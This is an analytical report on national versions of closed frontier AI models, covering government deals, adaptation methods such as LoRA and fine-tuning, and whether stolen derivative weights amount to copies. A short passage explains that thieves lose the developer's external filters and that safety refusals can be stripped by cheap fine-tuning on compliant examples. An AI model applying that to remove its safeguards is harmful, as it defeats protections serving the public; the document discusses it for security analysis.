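# National versions of closed frontier AI models and the security of their weights

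## Why countries ask for their own versions of closed AI models

A national variant of an AI model is a version adapted to one country's language, law and culture, or to the work of its government. The most capable models are closed, which means that their developers (chiefly the American companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) keep the underlying files to themselves and normally let outsiders use the models only through a hosted service. Since 2025 governments have signed a series of agreements with these companies, and OpenAI has set up a programme for them. Some of the agreements promise a customised model. Customising a model raises a security question as well as a commercial one, because it can create more copies of the files that the developer needs to protect.

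### Weights, training and access

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a relatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of what the developer paid for is in the weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The files are expensive to produce but small. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

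Pretraining first sets the values of a model's weights, which start out random. A training program feeds in trillions of tokens of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. For a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can currently do, this uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

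Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable one. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, and then on its own answers, scored by human raters, other models or automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. The model learns to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, mostly at this stage. Engineers often reserve the term "base model" for the model before post-training. For national variants, it is more useful to apply the term to the developer's finished general model, including its safety training, because adaptations usually start from that model.

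Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, narrower set of data, such as ten thousand questions about Estonian law with correct answers. It costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining costs because the weights need only small changes. The result is a set of derivative weights, which may be a complete altered model or an adapter, a small file of added weights that is useless without the base model. Distillation trains another model on a strong model's answers, which transfers some of the strong model's ability. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't require access to the strong model's weights.

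When people use a model through a hosted service, their text goes to machines the developer controls. The developer can log or filter their requests, suspend their accounts, or replace the model overnight. Someone who holds usable model files can run the model without anyone's permission. Fine-tuning is possible either way, since a developer can let a customer upload training data and use the adapted model through the hosted service without sending them the weights.

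### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A developer can't disable stolen model weights the way a user can disable a stolen password by changing it. A copy works as well as the original, and the thief can use it without contacting the developer again. Something similar happened in early 2023, when Meta shared the weights of a model called LLaMA fairly freely with researchers and someone posted them on the internet about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. An intelligence service that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer might not learn of it. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but any help it can give with a cyberattack would still be useful a year later unless defenders had improved in the meantime.

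The safeguards do not survive theft well either. Many of them operate outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff who look for abuse, and the power to close an account. The developer runs these, so a thief does not get them with the weights. The refusals that come from post-training are stored in the weights, but further training on a modest set of examples in which the model complies will usually remove them. This takes little compute because it changes the model's behavior without teaching it new knowledge. Hobbyists routinely do it to models whose weights are public.

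### What governments say they want

Much of the public evidence about what governments want comes from companies that want to sell to them, so it warrants some caution. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments want AI that speaks local languages with local accents, respects local law and reflects cultural norms, and they ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us" rather than just a translation. The only example OpenAI named at the time was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which it was piloting with local curricula and teaching methods.

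The complaint about language is plausible because models learn from text, and some languages have far more of it than others. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, notes that Cantonese and Korean each have around 80 million speakers and Indonesian more than 200 million, yet none has as much text as English or Mandarin. Pak-Sun Ting, founder of the Hong Kong company Votee AI, told Gordon that schools, hospitals and police in the city work in Cantonese, and that AI that does not cover them is "essentially useless". Ting sells a Cantonese model, but the point about public services would hold for any government.

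Countries also want models that can use state data. Ministries hold court records, health records and archives that exist nowhere else, and a model with access to them could be far more useful to officials. These records are sovereign data, which the state controls and wants to keep under its own law. When OpenAI (2025) announced its programme for governments, it presented data centres inside the country as a way to protect that sovereignty and let the country use its data for customisation "in a private and compliant way".

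Countries also want control, for different reasons. Gordon finds that European governments mostly want to keep personal data at home, that the Middle East and much of Asia hope for a domestic industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier cutting them off. Larger countries share this last fear. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, wants the country to have its own AI for this reason.

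These wishes have different implications for security. A developer can provide fluency, a national curriculum and a respectful tone through a hosted service, without moving the weights. But a hosted service can't fully protect a country from being cut off, because the developer keeps control of the model through its power to suspend the service. The more a government values independence, the more reason it has to ask for the weights themselves, or at least for a machine on its own soil that keeps running if the developer withdraws.

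Cost is the main reason for adapting an existing model. OpenAI believes that few countries could develop a frontier model themselves. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it, since Gordon puts the spending of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of billions of dollars. A country can have its own model for much less if it accepts one less capable than those at the frontier. Votee trained its model for about $250,000, and Ting argues that governments do not need the most powerful systems. South Korea is running a state-sponsored contest for the best domestic model, and the telecoms company Indosat is building one for Indonesian languages. Anyone can also download a capable Chinese model for free and adapt it.

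So a closed model has to compete with options that give the state complete possession. OpenAI acknowledged this demand when it added its freely downloadable models to its programme for governments (*Open weights and AI for all*, 2025). The weights of those models are already public, so there is no need to protect them from theft. The security problem arises when a government wants its own version of a model with abilities that only closed models have.

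### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme on May 7, 2025, as an extension of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. It offered to help partner countries build data centres on their own territory, to provide citizens with a ChatGPT localised in language and culture, and to raise a national fund for start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted at the time that it was unclear how far the company would go in customising ChatGPT. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios only that the deals would differ and that some places might want a model for a specific purpose. The United States government is also involved, because its export controls help determine where OpenAI can deploy its technology.

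The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and matching Emirati investment in the United States. Few countries can pay for a project of this size, but Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in Fortune (2025) that the company would also work with those that could not. OpenAI has a looser arrangement in Norway, where it is an early customer of a data centre that Nscale and Aker own in equal shares, according to its *Introducing Stargate Norway*. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026 over energy costs and regulation, according to *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026).

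During 2026 the programme moved towards getting more people to use the existing products. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs it, announced new strands in education, health, skills and disaster response. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists the first education partners as seven countries, including Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan, and a body representing Italian universities. Malta's agreement shows how little customisation a partnership may involve. Under terms published in May (OpenAI, 2026), people who complete an AI course from the University of Malta receive a year of ChatGPT Plus, the ordinary paid product. The Maltese economy minister, Silvio Schembri, spoke of skills and access for every citizen but did not mention a Maltese model. Chile's agreement of November 17 is even more limited. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants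 and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a non-binding memorandum on training civil servants and helping start-ups, with no commitment to invest or buy.

It is hard to say exactly how many countries have joined, and the total depends on whether one counts a memorandum or a school licence as joining. Eleven had signed up by January 2026, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. Malta and Chile joined later, which suggests at least thirteen by December, and OpenAI (2026) announced that Singapore had entered the education strand in May. The total is a poor guide to the number of national variants, since the Maltese and Chilean agreements show that a country can join without receiving one.

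OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, applies to localised versions of ChatGPT in every country. Localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If local law requires OpenAI to omit information, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short statement on security. The company promises layered protection that increases as its models become more capable, including safeguards built into the hardware, encryption, and a network design in which no user or device is trusted by default. It promises to oversee everyone with access to its models and to give no person or organisation access without its direct approval. It also promises to review the risks before deploying each new model, and accepts that some advanced models may be too risky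 for certain locations. A partner country might therefore get a weaker model than the one OpenAI runs at home.

These commitments are sensible but general. OpenAI names no external security standard or outside auditor. It could still approve a foreign government or data-centre operator under its promise about approval, and the statement does not make clear who would hold the weights of a customised model.

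### Offers from other developers

Google comes closest to meeting the demand for independence. Its Distributed Cloud product runs the Gemini models in a customer's own building, and Sambi (2026), the Google vice president in charge of it, describes a version that runs fully disconnected on hardware Google supplies. According to DataCentreNews UK, Google says it cannot shut this version down remotely. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that several Singaporean government agencies were among the early users. The product changes where a model runs, and a customer can use it without having the model adapted for its country.

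xAI has made a deal on the Emirati scale. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) announced a framework agreement with Saudi Arabia and the state-backed company Humain to build data centres in the kingdom and to deploy Grok, xAI's model, nationwide. Humain has not tied itself to one supplier. In September 2026, Gordon reports, it presented an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

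Anthropic's agreements with governments have a different emphasis. Anthropic says its agreement with Rwanda gives public-sector developers access to its model Claude, with training and usage credits. In March, Anthropic (2026) announced a memorandum with Australia that centres on safety research with the country's AI Safety Institute, and neither this research nor the access in Rwanda requires a separate national model.

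The announcements mostly leave out the details that determine whether such deals weaken the protection of frontier models. One is who holds the weights when a developer makes a national variant, which could be the developer, the government or the company that runs the data centre. Another is how much permission to fine-tune reveals about the underlying model, if the government receives that permission but no files. A third is how many more copies need guarding once ten or twenty countries have their own versions.

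## What counts as a national variant, and which kinds create new weights

Some national versions of AI models have no weights of their own. A developer can make ChatGPT behave quite differently in one country by adding a page of instructions, and a thief who stole that version would gain only the page. Other methods produce a second complete model. Companies and governments use words like "localised", "customised" and "adapted" for all these methods, so it is hard to tell from an announcement whether there are new weights to guard.

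Real cases are easier to sort if we define a national variant more strictly, as a version of a base model that someone has deliberately made to behave differently for one country. This excludes an ordinary model running in a data centre on national soil, a model that a country trains from scratch, and a general model that has become better at one language for users everywhere. The definition doesn't require a government's involvement or new weights, which only some methods create.

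The table lists the usual methods, starting with the one that changes the model least. The sizes assume a base model of a trillion weights, stored at one byte each.

| Method | What changes | New files afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and document retrieval | The text that goes into the model | A prompt of a few pages and a searchable index of documents, but no weights |
| Better local-language training of the global model | The one model that everybody uses | A new version of the global model, which replaces the old one, and no national file |
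| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Up to several gigabytes, or a further terabyte if someone merges the adapter into the base model |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | A complete model of a terabyte, plus copies saved during training |
| Continued pretraining on a national corpus | Potentially every weight, and sometimes the vocabulary | One or two complete models of a terabyte or slightly more, plus copies saved during training |

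### Instructions and documents

The developer or customer of a hosted model can add a system prompt before the user's question, which users normally don't see. The system prompt might tell the model to answer in Estonian, follow the national curriculum and give the local emergency number. It doesn't change the weights, so deleting it immediately restores the general model.

Retrieval supplies a model with facts from documents such as laws or textbooks. An engineer splits the documents into passages, and a second, much smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt. An index of a million passages, with 1,536 four-byte numbers for each, takes up about 6 gigabytes. The indexed documents may be sensitive, but nobody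 can use them to run a model.

For law, this has advantages over training. A ministry can replace a repealed statute the same day, and an official can look up the passage behind an answer. Abu Dhabi has chosen a related approach. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a project that converts a set of government policies and regulations into a form AI systems can process, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and a pilot is running on food imports.

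However, instructions can only draw on abilities a model already has. Telling a model to write good Icelandic does little if its training included hardly any Icelandic text.

### Improving the model that everyone shares

In an early case, Iceland's government and the language-technology company Miðeind worked with OpenAI on GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to OpenAI, Miðeind had earlier tried to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. For GPT-4, about forty volunteers helped with post-training instead. The model produced four answers to each prompt, a volunteer picked the best one and corrected it, and OpenAI used the corrected answers for further training.

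The work improved Icelandic in the general GPT-4 model that everyone used. Under the definition above, Iceland did not receive a national variant, even though its government had sought the work. This is the best outcome for the security of the weights because there is no extra file to protect.

The method works for requests that nobody else objects to. Users in Brazil lose nothing when ChatGPT's Icelandic improves. But two governments that want opposite answers about a disputed border can't both get them from the same model unless the developer adds different instructions for each. The country also gains no control, because the developer decides what goes into the next version.

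### How an adapter works

When a customer wants the weights themselves to change, but not by much, the usual tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, large rectangular tables by which the program multiplies the numbers that represent the text. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model then uses

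W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

The product BA is a full 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, so the adapter can alter every weight in W, but only in a restricted way. A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B computes 8,192 corrections from only those 16. A higher rank allows more of these intermediate numbers and enlarges the file in proportion. Training starts with B set to zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

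If the same ratio held throughout a trillion-weight model, the adapter would have about 3.9 billion numbers and take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Adapters can be far smaller. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and got a 35-megabyte file for a 350-gigabyte model. They calculated that a hundred such adaptations would need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred complete models.

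A hosted service can therefore keep one base model loaded and apply an Estonian adapter to one request and a Korean adapter to the next. Alternatively, the developer can do the addition once and save W' in place of W. The merged variant takes slightly less computation to run, but it is a complete model, as large as the base. So users would not notice whether a national variant is stored as an adapter of a few gigabytes, which is useless without the base model, or as a terabyte model that needs no other file.

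### Full fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Full fine-tuning lets the training program adjust every weight, and it always produces a complete model. Training programs also regularly save checkpoints so that a crash does not waste the whole run, and each checkpoint contains the entire model at that moment. One project can produce several complete copies before anyone uses the result, and they remain until somebody deletes them. Many checkpoints also contain running statistics that the program keeps for every weight. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight during training, or 16 terabytes for a trillion-weight model.

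Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training with a national corpus, such as newspapers, court judgments or archives, to add knowledge that the base model lacks. Engineers sometimes also extend the vocabulary, because one designed mainly for English may break an Estonian word into many pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. Each new token adds a row of weights to the file.

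Training on raw text can weaken both helpfulness and refusals, so the developer usually has to repeat some post-training afterwards. That can leave two complete national models, one from before the repeated post-training and one from after it. The earlier model would be a poor assistant but might also refuse less, so both need protection.

### When an adapter is enough

Hu and colleagues reported that adapters did as well as full fine-tuning, but Biderman and colleagues (2024) later found that adapters learned clearly less at the ranks people normally choose, though they also did less damage to the model's other abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, they trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics. Some runs used about 100,000 questions with answers, and others used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. The changes from full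 fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter allows.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Thinking Machines Lab in which adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, provided that the adapters covered all the main matrices in the model. Adapters fell behind once the data exceeded what they could hold. For reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own answers, even a rank-1 adapter was enough, because each score carries very little information, perhaps one bit. Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each would yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model of 8 billion weights has about 3 million numbers to store them in.

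Much of what governments ask for seems to fall within this limit. A few thousand good examples can give a model a respectful tone, official terminology or a preferred way of teaching. A language or a legal system can require much more data. At the University of Tartu, Kuulmets, Purason and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on about 5 billion tokens, mostly Estonian, and its Estonian improved markedly. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) did the same for Japanese and found that performance kept rising as the training data grew to 100 billion tokens. That is less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3, so many states can afford the method.

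The best-known legal example is a custom model that Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, developed with OpenAI in 2024. Harvey had tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval and found both inadequate for case law research. The custom model was trained on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with Delaware cases and then adding the rest of the United States. Lawyers who compared answers preferred it to GPT-4 97% of the time, though both companies had a commercial interest in that figure. The amount of data is a useful guide to what a national legal model might involve.

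These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that were initially weak in the relevant language or law. Current frontier models probably need less help. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's technique, who said the company can tune a model for a local dialect with subtle changes that make better use of samples already in its pretraining data. Continued pretraining makes most sense for material that was never in that data, such as an unpublished state archive or a language with very little text online.

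### Estonia's version of ChatGPT

Estonia's version of ChatGPT has the fullest public record. It is part of AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), a national schools programme that the state and private donors fund equally. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would provide ChatGPT Edu and access for building other software. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, about 900 students tried the adapted app in late 2025, and all upper secondary schools got it in January 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts. In November, Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems, noted that the programme is expanding into vocational education.

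The app is a national variant by any sensible definition, because it behaves very differently from ordinary ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about the Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. It replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and directs students in distress to Estonian services. Educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the team keeps testing the app against them and adjusting it.

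A system prompt could produce all of this behaviour, and most of the evidence points to one. The plan that the programme's head, Visak (2025), presented in October 2025 includes developing a "master prompt". OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes an educational ChatGPT "with prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture". Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the team also refines the app's system instructions in response to user feedback, which is much quicker to do by editing a prompt than by retraining a model. Plantera reports in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer* that the app runs on the latest ChatGPT model. Keeping up with new models is easier with a prompt, because fine-tuned weights remain tied to the model they came from.

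The October plan also provides for a choice of "adapted models" after a test period, and later slides by Visak (2026) list an "adapted model for students". Either phrase could refer to a prompt or to new weights. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that the agreement with the government forbids OpenAI and Google to train their models on students' conversations. The agreement would not necessarily stop OpenAI from training on textbooks or curricula. But none of these accounts mentions separate Estonian weights, and a prompt would explain everything they describe.

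Estonia may also be getting some of what Iceland got. Thian writes that AI Leap works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve how ChatGPT and Google's Gemini perform in Estonian, and Visak's later slides list the institute's benchmarking among the programme's activities. If the developers use the benchmark results to train their general models, every Estonian speaker will benefit without a separate model.

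### Japan's custom model

OpenAI made a model for Japan two years before the Estonian app reached schools. When it opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, it offered local businesses early access to a version of GPT-4 customised for Japanese. OpenAI said the model translated and summarised Japanese better, cost less and ran up to three times faster than its predecessor. The model was a product for companies rather than the state, but it counts as a national variant because OpenAI built it for one country's language.

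The model almost certainly had its own weights. Instructions make a model slightly slower because they add text to process, and an ordinary adapter does not speed it up. A threefold gain in speed suggests a different or more efficient model underneath. OpenAI did not say whether it fine-tuned an existing model, continued pretraining one or did something else.

The advantage did not last long. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4o to users everywhere, with a new vocabulary that encoded a sample of Japanese text in 1.4 times fewer tokens. General models improve so quickly that a developer has to keep remaking a separate national model or let it fall behind. This gives developers a commercial reason to prefer prompts, small adapters and better training of the shared model, which are also better for security.

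### The version for the Emirati government

The clearest report of a government variant with its own weights is about the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT tuned for the country. OpenAI officials told him that the Emirati government would use it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. The companies were still settling the details, but the result would probably be a fine-tuned model that was fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might also restrict some content.

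Fine-tuning always produces derivative weights, so if OpenAI finished this version as Albergotti describes it, a set of Emirati weights exists, though its form is less certain. He writes that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets, which would cost too much, but "adds new layers" through post-training. Taken literally, that means extra weights on top of an unchanged base model, much like an adapter. It could also be a loose description of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the existing weights and produces a complete model. The phrase is too vague to tell which he means, and the difference matters a great deal for protecting GPT models.

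Ordinary ChatGPT also remains available in the country. OpenAI plans to adjust it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when it does so. Strictly speaking, this makes it a national variant too, but a very limited one that filters or instructions could produce without new weights.

By late 2026, public accounts no longer mentioned the government version. On November 2 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations there. The state news agency's account, carried in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), mentions GPT models running on machines inside the country, the machine-readable regulations, and a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to spread OpenAI's models in government, business and education. It does not mention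 a model tuned for the UAE. Local computing does not imply one either, because OpenAI already offered it there to customers of its standard business and education products, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*.

OpenAI may have dropped the project, delayed it or delivered it without publicity. A state news agency has little reason to advertise a chatbot with political restrictions, so the omission is only weak evidence that the project ended. The Abu Dhabi government project announced in November would work with a standard model and a set of documents.

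### Tone, facts and political content

The Emirati project had a political purpose as well as a linguistic one. Someone who worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hopes the chatbot will "project a political line consistent with the monarchy’s". On the day his article appeared, OpenAI published its rule that localisation may change tone but not facts. Under that rule, a chatbot could describe the monarchy's policies in a warmer tone, but it could not leave out well-documented criticism or present the official position as undisputed.

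But the rule may not apply to a version OpenAI develops with G42 for government use, because OpenAI makes the promise for services it provides directly to consumers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) only encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principles. It also makes an exception for localisation that concerns "legal compliance", so even the consumer version could omit criticism of a ruler where the law forbids it, as long as it marks the omission.

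Objectivity is also not among the strictest rules in the document. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version. The model follows user-level rules by default, but a developer or user can override them. This is reasonable when a student wants a one-sided speech for a debate, but a government customer could also ask for one-sided answers without breaking that particular rule.

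Critics saw the difficulty in the programme's original promise of customisation. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* asks whether ChatGPT will give the same information about women's rights, religious freedom or political dissent in every market. It argues that localisation could come to serve governments' preferences rather than protect universal rights, and that OpenAI's documents never make the limits clear.

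OpenAI says some limits apply everywhere, including in its programme for governments. It says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, and will not let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. In consumer products, it also promises to mark any information it adds for local reasons. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that in products such as ChatGPT, the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

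That answer is fair for the consumer product, where the limits are now fairly specific. It is less convincing for a government version, because the remaining prohibitions cover extreme cases and leave a lot of room for ordinary bias. An assistant that drafts letters for a foreign ministry should presumably follow the ministry's policy, whether the country is a democracy or a monarchy. The same assistant would be more troubling in a school, where students might take its account of their government as neutral.

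Democracies also worry about political content. Ethicists at the University of Tartu examined the Estonian app, and TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarises their findings. One of the twelve risks they identified is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. A government may therefore want some say over a model's values without planning to censor it. The Tartu group also warned that a domestic replacement might be worse and less secure.

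How a model is adapted affects how easily anyone could discover a political slant. If the slant is in a system prompt, an auditor with access can read it in a few minutes. If it comes from fine-tuning, the auditor has to look for it in the model's answers, for instance by putting the same questions to the national and global versions. But the global version is not a neutral standard. OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026) summarises a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that major chatbots were already more likely to refuse to write criticism of leaders in restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia. And if only Emirati officials can use the Emirati version, outsiders cannot make the comparison.

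## When a fine-tuned version amounts to a copy of the original model

If someone stole the Emirati government's version of ChatGPT, the damage to OpenAI would depend on whether the thief got an adapter or a complete tuned model. A complete model might be almost as valuable as the general model it was tuned from, even if every weight differed slightly.

As a practical test, a file counts as a copy of the base model if its holder can use it to run the base model's abilities or to rebuild them cheaply. The natural benchmark for "cheaply" is the cost of getting the same abilities without the file. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) names two ways to do that, pretraining an equivalent model or distilling one from the original's outputs, and puts their costs at the same order of magnitude. So a file that cuts the cost to around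 1% of pretraining gives its holder most of what the developer paid for, while one that saves only a tenth does not.

Whether a fine-tuned version amounts to a copy is a separate question from whether it descends from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantisation or merging. Researchers can sometimes trace such descent without looking at the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes one method, which measures how well each model predicts certain training examples. That might help a developer recognise a stolen variant, but it does not show how much ability the variant has.

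### Five kinds of stolen file

The table applies the test to a base model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. It assumes the distilled model has 8 billion weights.

| Stolen file | Approximate size | What the thief still lacks | Base copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | Up to 8 gigabytes | The entire base model | No |
| Merged variant | 1 terabyte | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Fully fine-tuned model | 1 terabyte | Any abilities that the tuning damaged | Yes, unless the damage is severe |
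| Model quantised to 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | A little accuracy | Yes, but less so with harsher compression |
| Small distilled model | 8 gigabytes | The base model's weights and much of its ability | Usually not, though it may have particular skills |

An adapter alone does not amount to a copy of the original model because it contains only corrections. A thief who has B and A knows what to add to the original weights W but doesn't know W itself. The file does reveal the dimensions of the matrices it fits, which hints at the base model's design. Stealing both the adapter and the merged variant is more dangerous, because the thief can then subtract BA from the merged weights W' to get W, apart from rounding errors.

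Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits (binary digits). *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that cut most weights to three or four bits, and one that goes as low as two with minimal loss. Developers also quantise their own models. In OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the large blocks called experts use four bits per weight, according to zeromodels' *gpt-oss-20b*, a page for programmers. Nobody can restore the discarded digits, so the thief never gets the exact original, but the model still runs and can do nearly everything it could before. Harsher compression eventually leaves a weaker model rather than a copy, and only testing can show where that happens.

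Distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers, are the hardest to classify. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song et al., 2026) gives scores for an 8-billion-weight model from the Chinese Qwen family before and after training on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its score rose from 8% to 46% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 28% to 61% on difficult science questions. Someone who stole the distilled model would get a good part of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, but none of its weights and presumably much less of its knowledge. Rebuilding the rest of DeepSeek-R1 would cost about as much as it would without the stolen model. The stolen model would, however, serve as a good copy of the Qwen model that the training started from. If OpenAI made its faster Japanese GPT-4 by distillation, which it has not said, the theft of that model would have been less serious than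 the theft of GPT-4. This is less reassuring for a developer worried about one skill, such as finding software flaws, because distillation might have transferred that skill.

### How little fine-tuning changes the weights

A fully fine-tuned model usually passes the test because tuning makes only small changes to weights that pretraining has already set. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far each stage of training moved the weights of several open models. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by about 37% of their norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), supervised fine-tuning on example answers by about 15%, and reinforcement learning or training on preferences between answers by only about 0.1%. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports that when a small vision model was tuned on pictures of cars, the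 change was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the pretrained weights.

A small change in the weights can still alter behaviour greatly. Shiromani compared each trained change with random changes of the same size and found that supervised fine-tuning shifted the model's predictions about five times as much as the random changes did. For preference training, the ratio ranged from 378 to more than 22,000. A national variant might therefore refuse different questions or take a different political line even though its weights are extremely close to the base model's. A developer can infer little about the variant's behaviour from that closeness, but it does suggest that the variant retains most of what the base model learned in pretraining.

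The changes are also uneven. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning altered only 5% to 30% of the weights in the ten models they examined. Rounding may explain part of this. Shiromani shows that when a training program keeps weights only in a common 16-bit format, rounding erases steps smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers in that format, which froze between 36% and 99% of the weights in his experiments. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025), which looks at whole matrices, reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model mainly strengthened the patterns that were already strongest and left the others nearly unchanged.

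Research on compression gives a more practical measure. In 2024 Liu and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and kept one bit for each difference, recording whether the weight had gone up or down. They also kept one number per matrix for the average size of the change. For example, differences of +0.002, −0.001 and +0.003 would become +0.002, −0.002 and +0.002. After briefly calibrating those averages, they added the compressed differences back to the base model's weights. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 Chat, the rebuilt model scored 7.06 on a conversation test and 49% on school mathematics problems, compared with 7.12 and 48% for the real tuned model.

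The method worked less well on more heavily fine-tuned models. When Li and colleagues increased the number of mathematics examples used to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 100,000 to 14 million, the average change per weight grew more than fourfold. On five heavily tuned recent models, using one bit per weight lost 56% of performance. Their own method, which adds a low-rank correction to the one-bit version and takes up an eighth of the space of a 16-bit model, kept about 94%.

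These figures are for files that almost reproduce the tuned model's behaviour. An exact record of the differences takes far more space. *ULPack* (2026) compressed the differences between GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and a tuned version without any loss, and the file was 66% as large as the weights it described. Tuning had changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, most of which hardly affect behaviour. Comparing two models' files bit by bit would therefore be a bad way to decide whether one is a copy of the other.

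The compression results also mean that developers can store a fully fine-tuned national variant as a difference file, which, like an adapter, does not meet the test for a copy on its own. At two bits per weight, the file for a trillion-weight model would take up about 250 gigabytes. But any machine that serves the variant still needs the base model, so this protects only the stored file.

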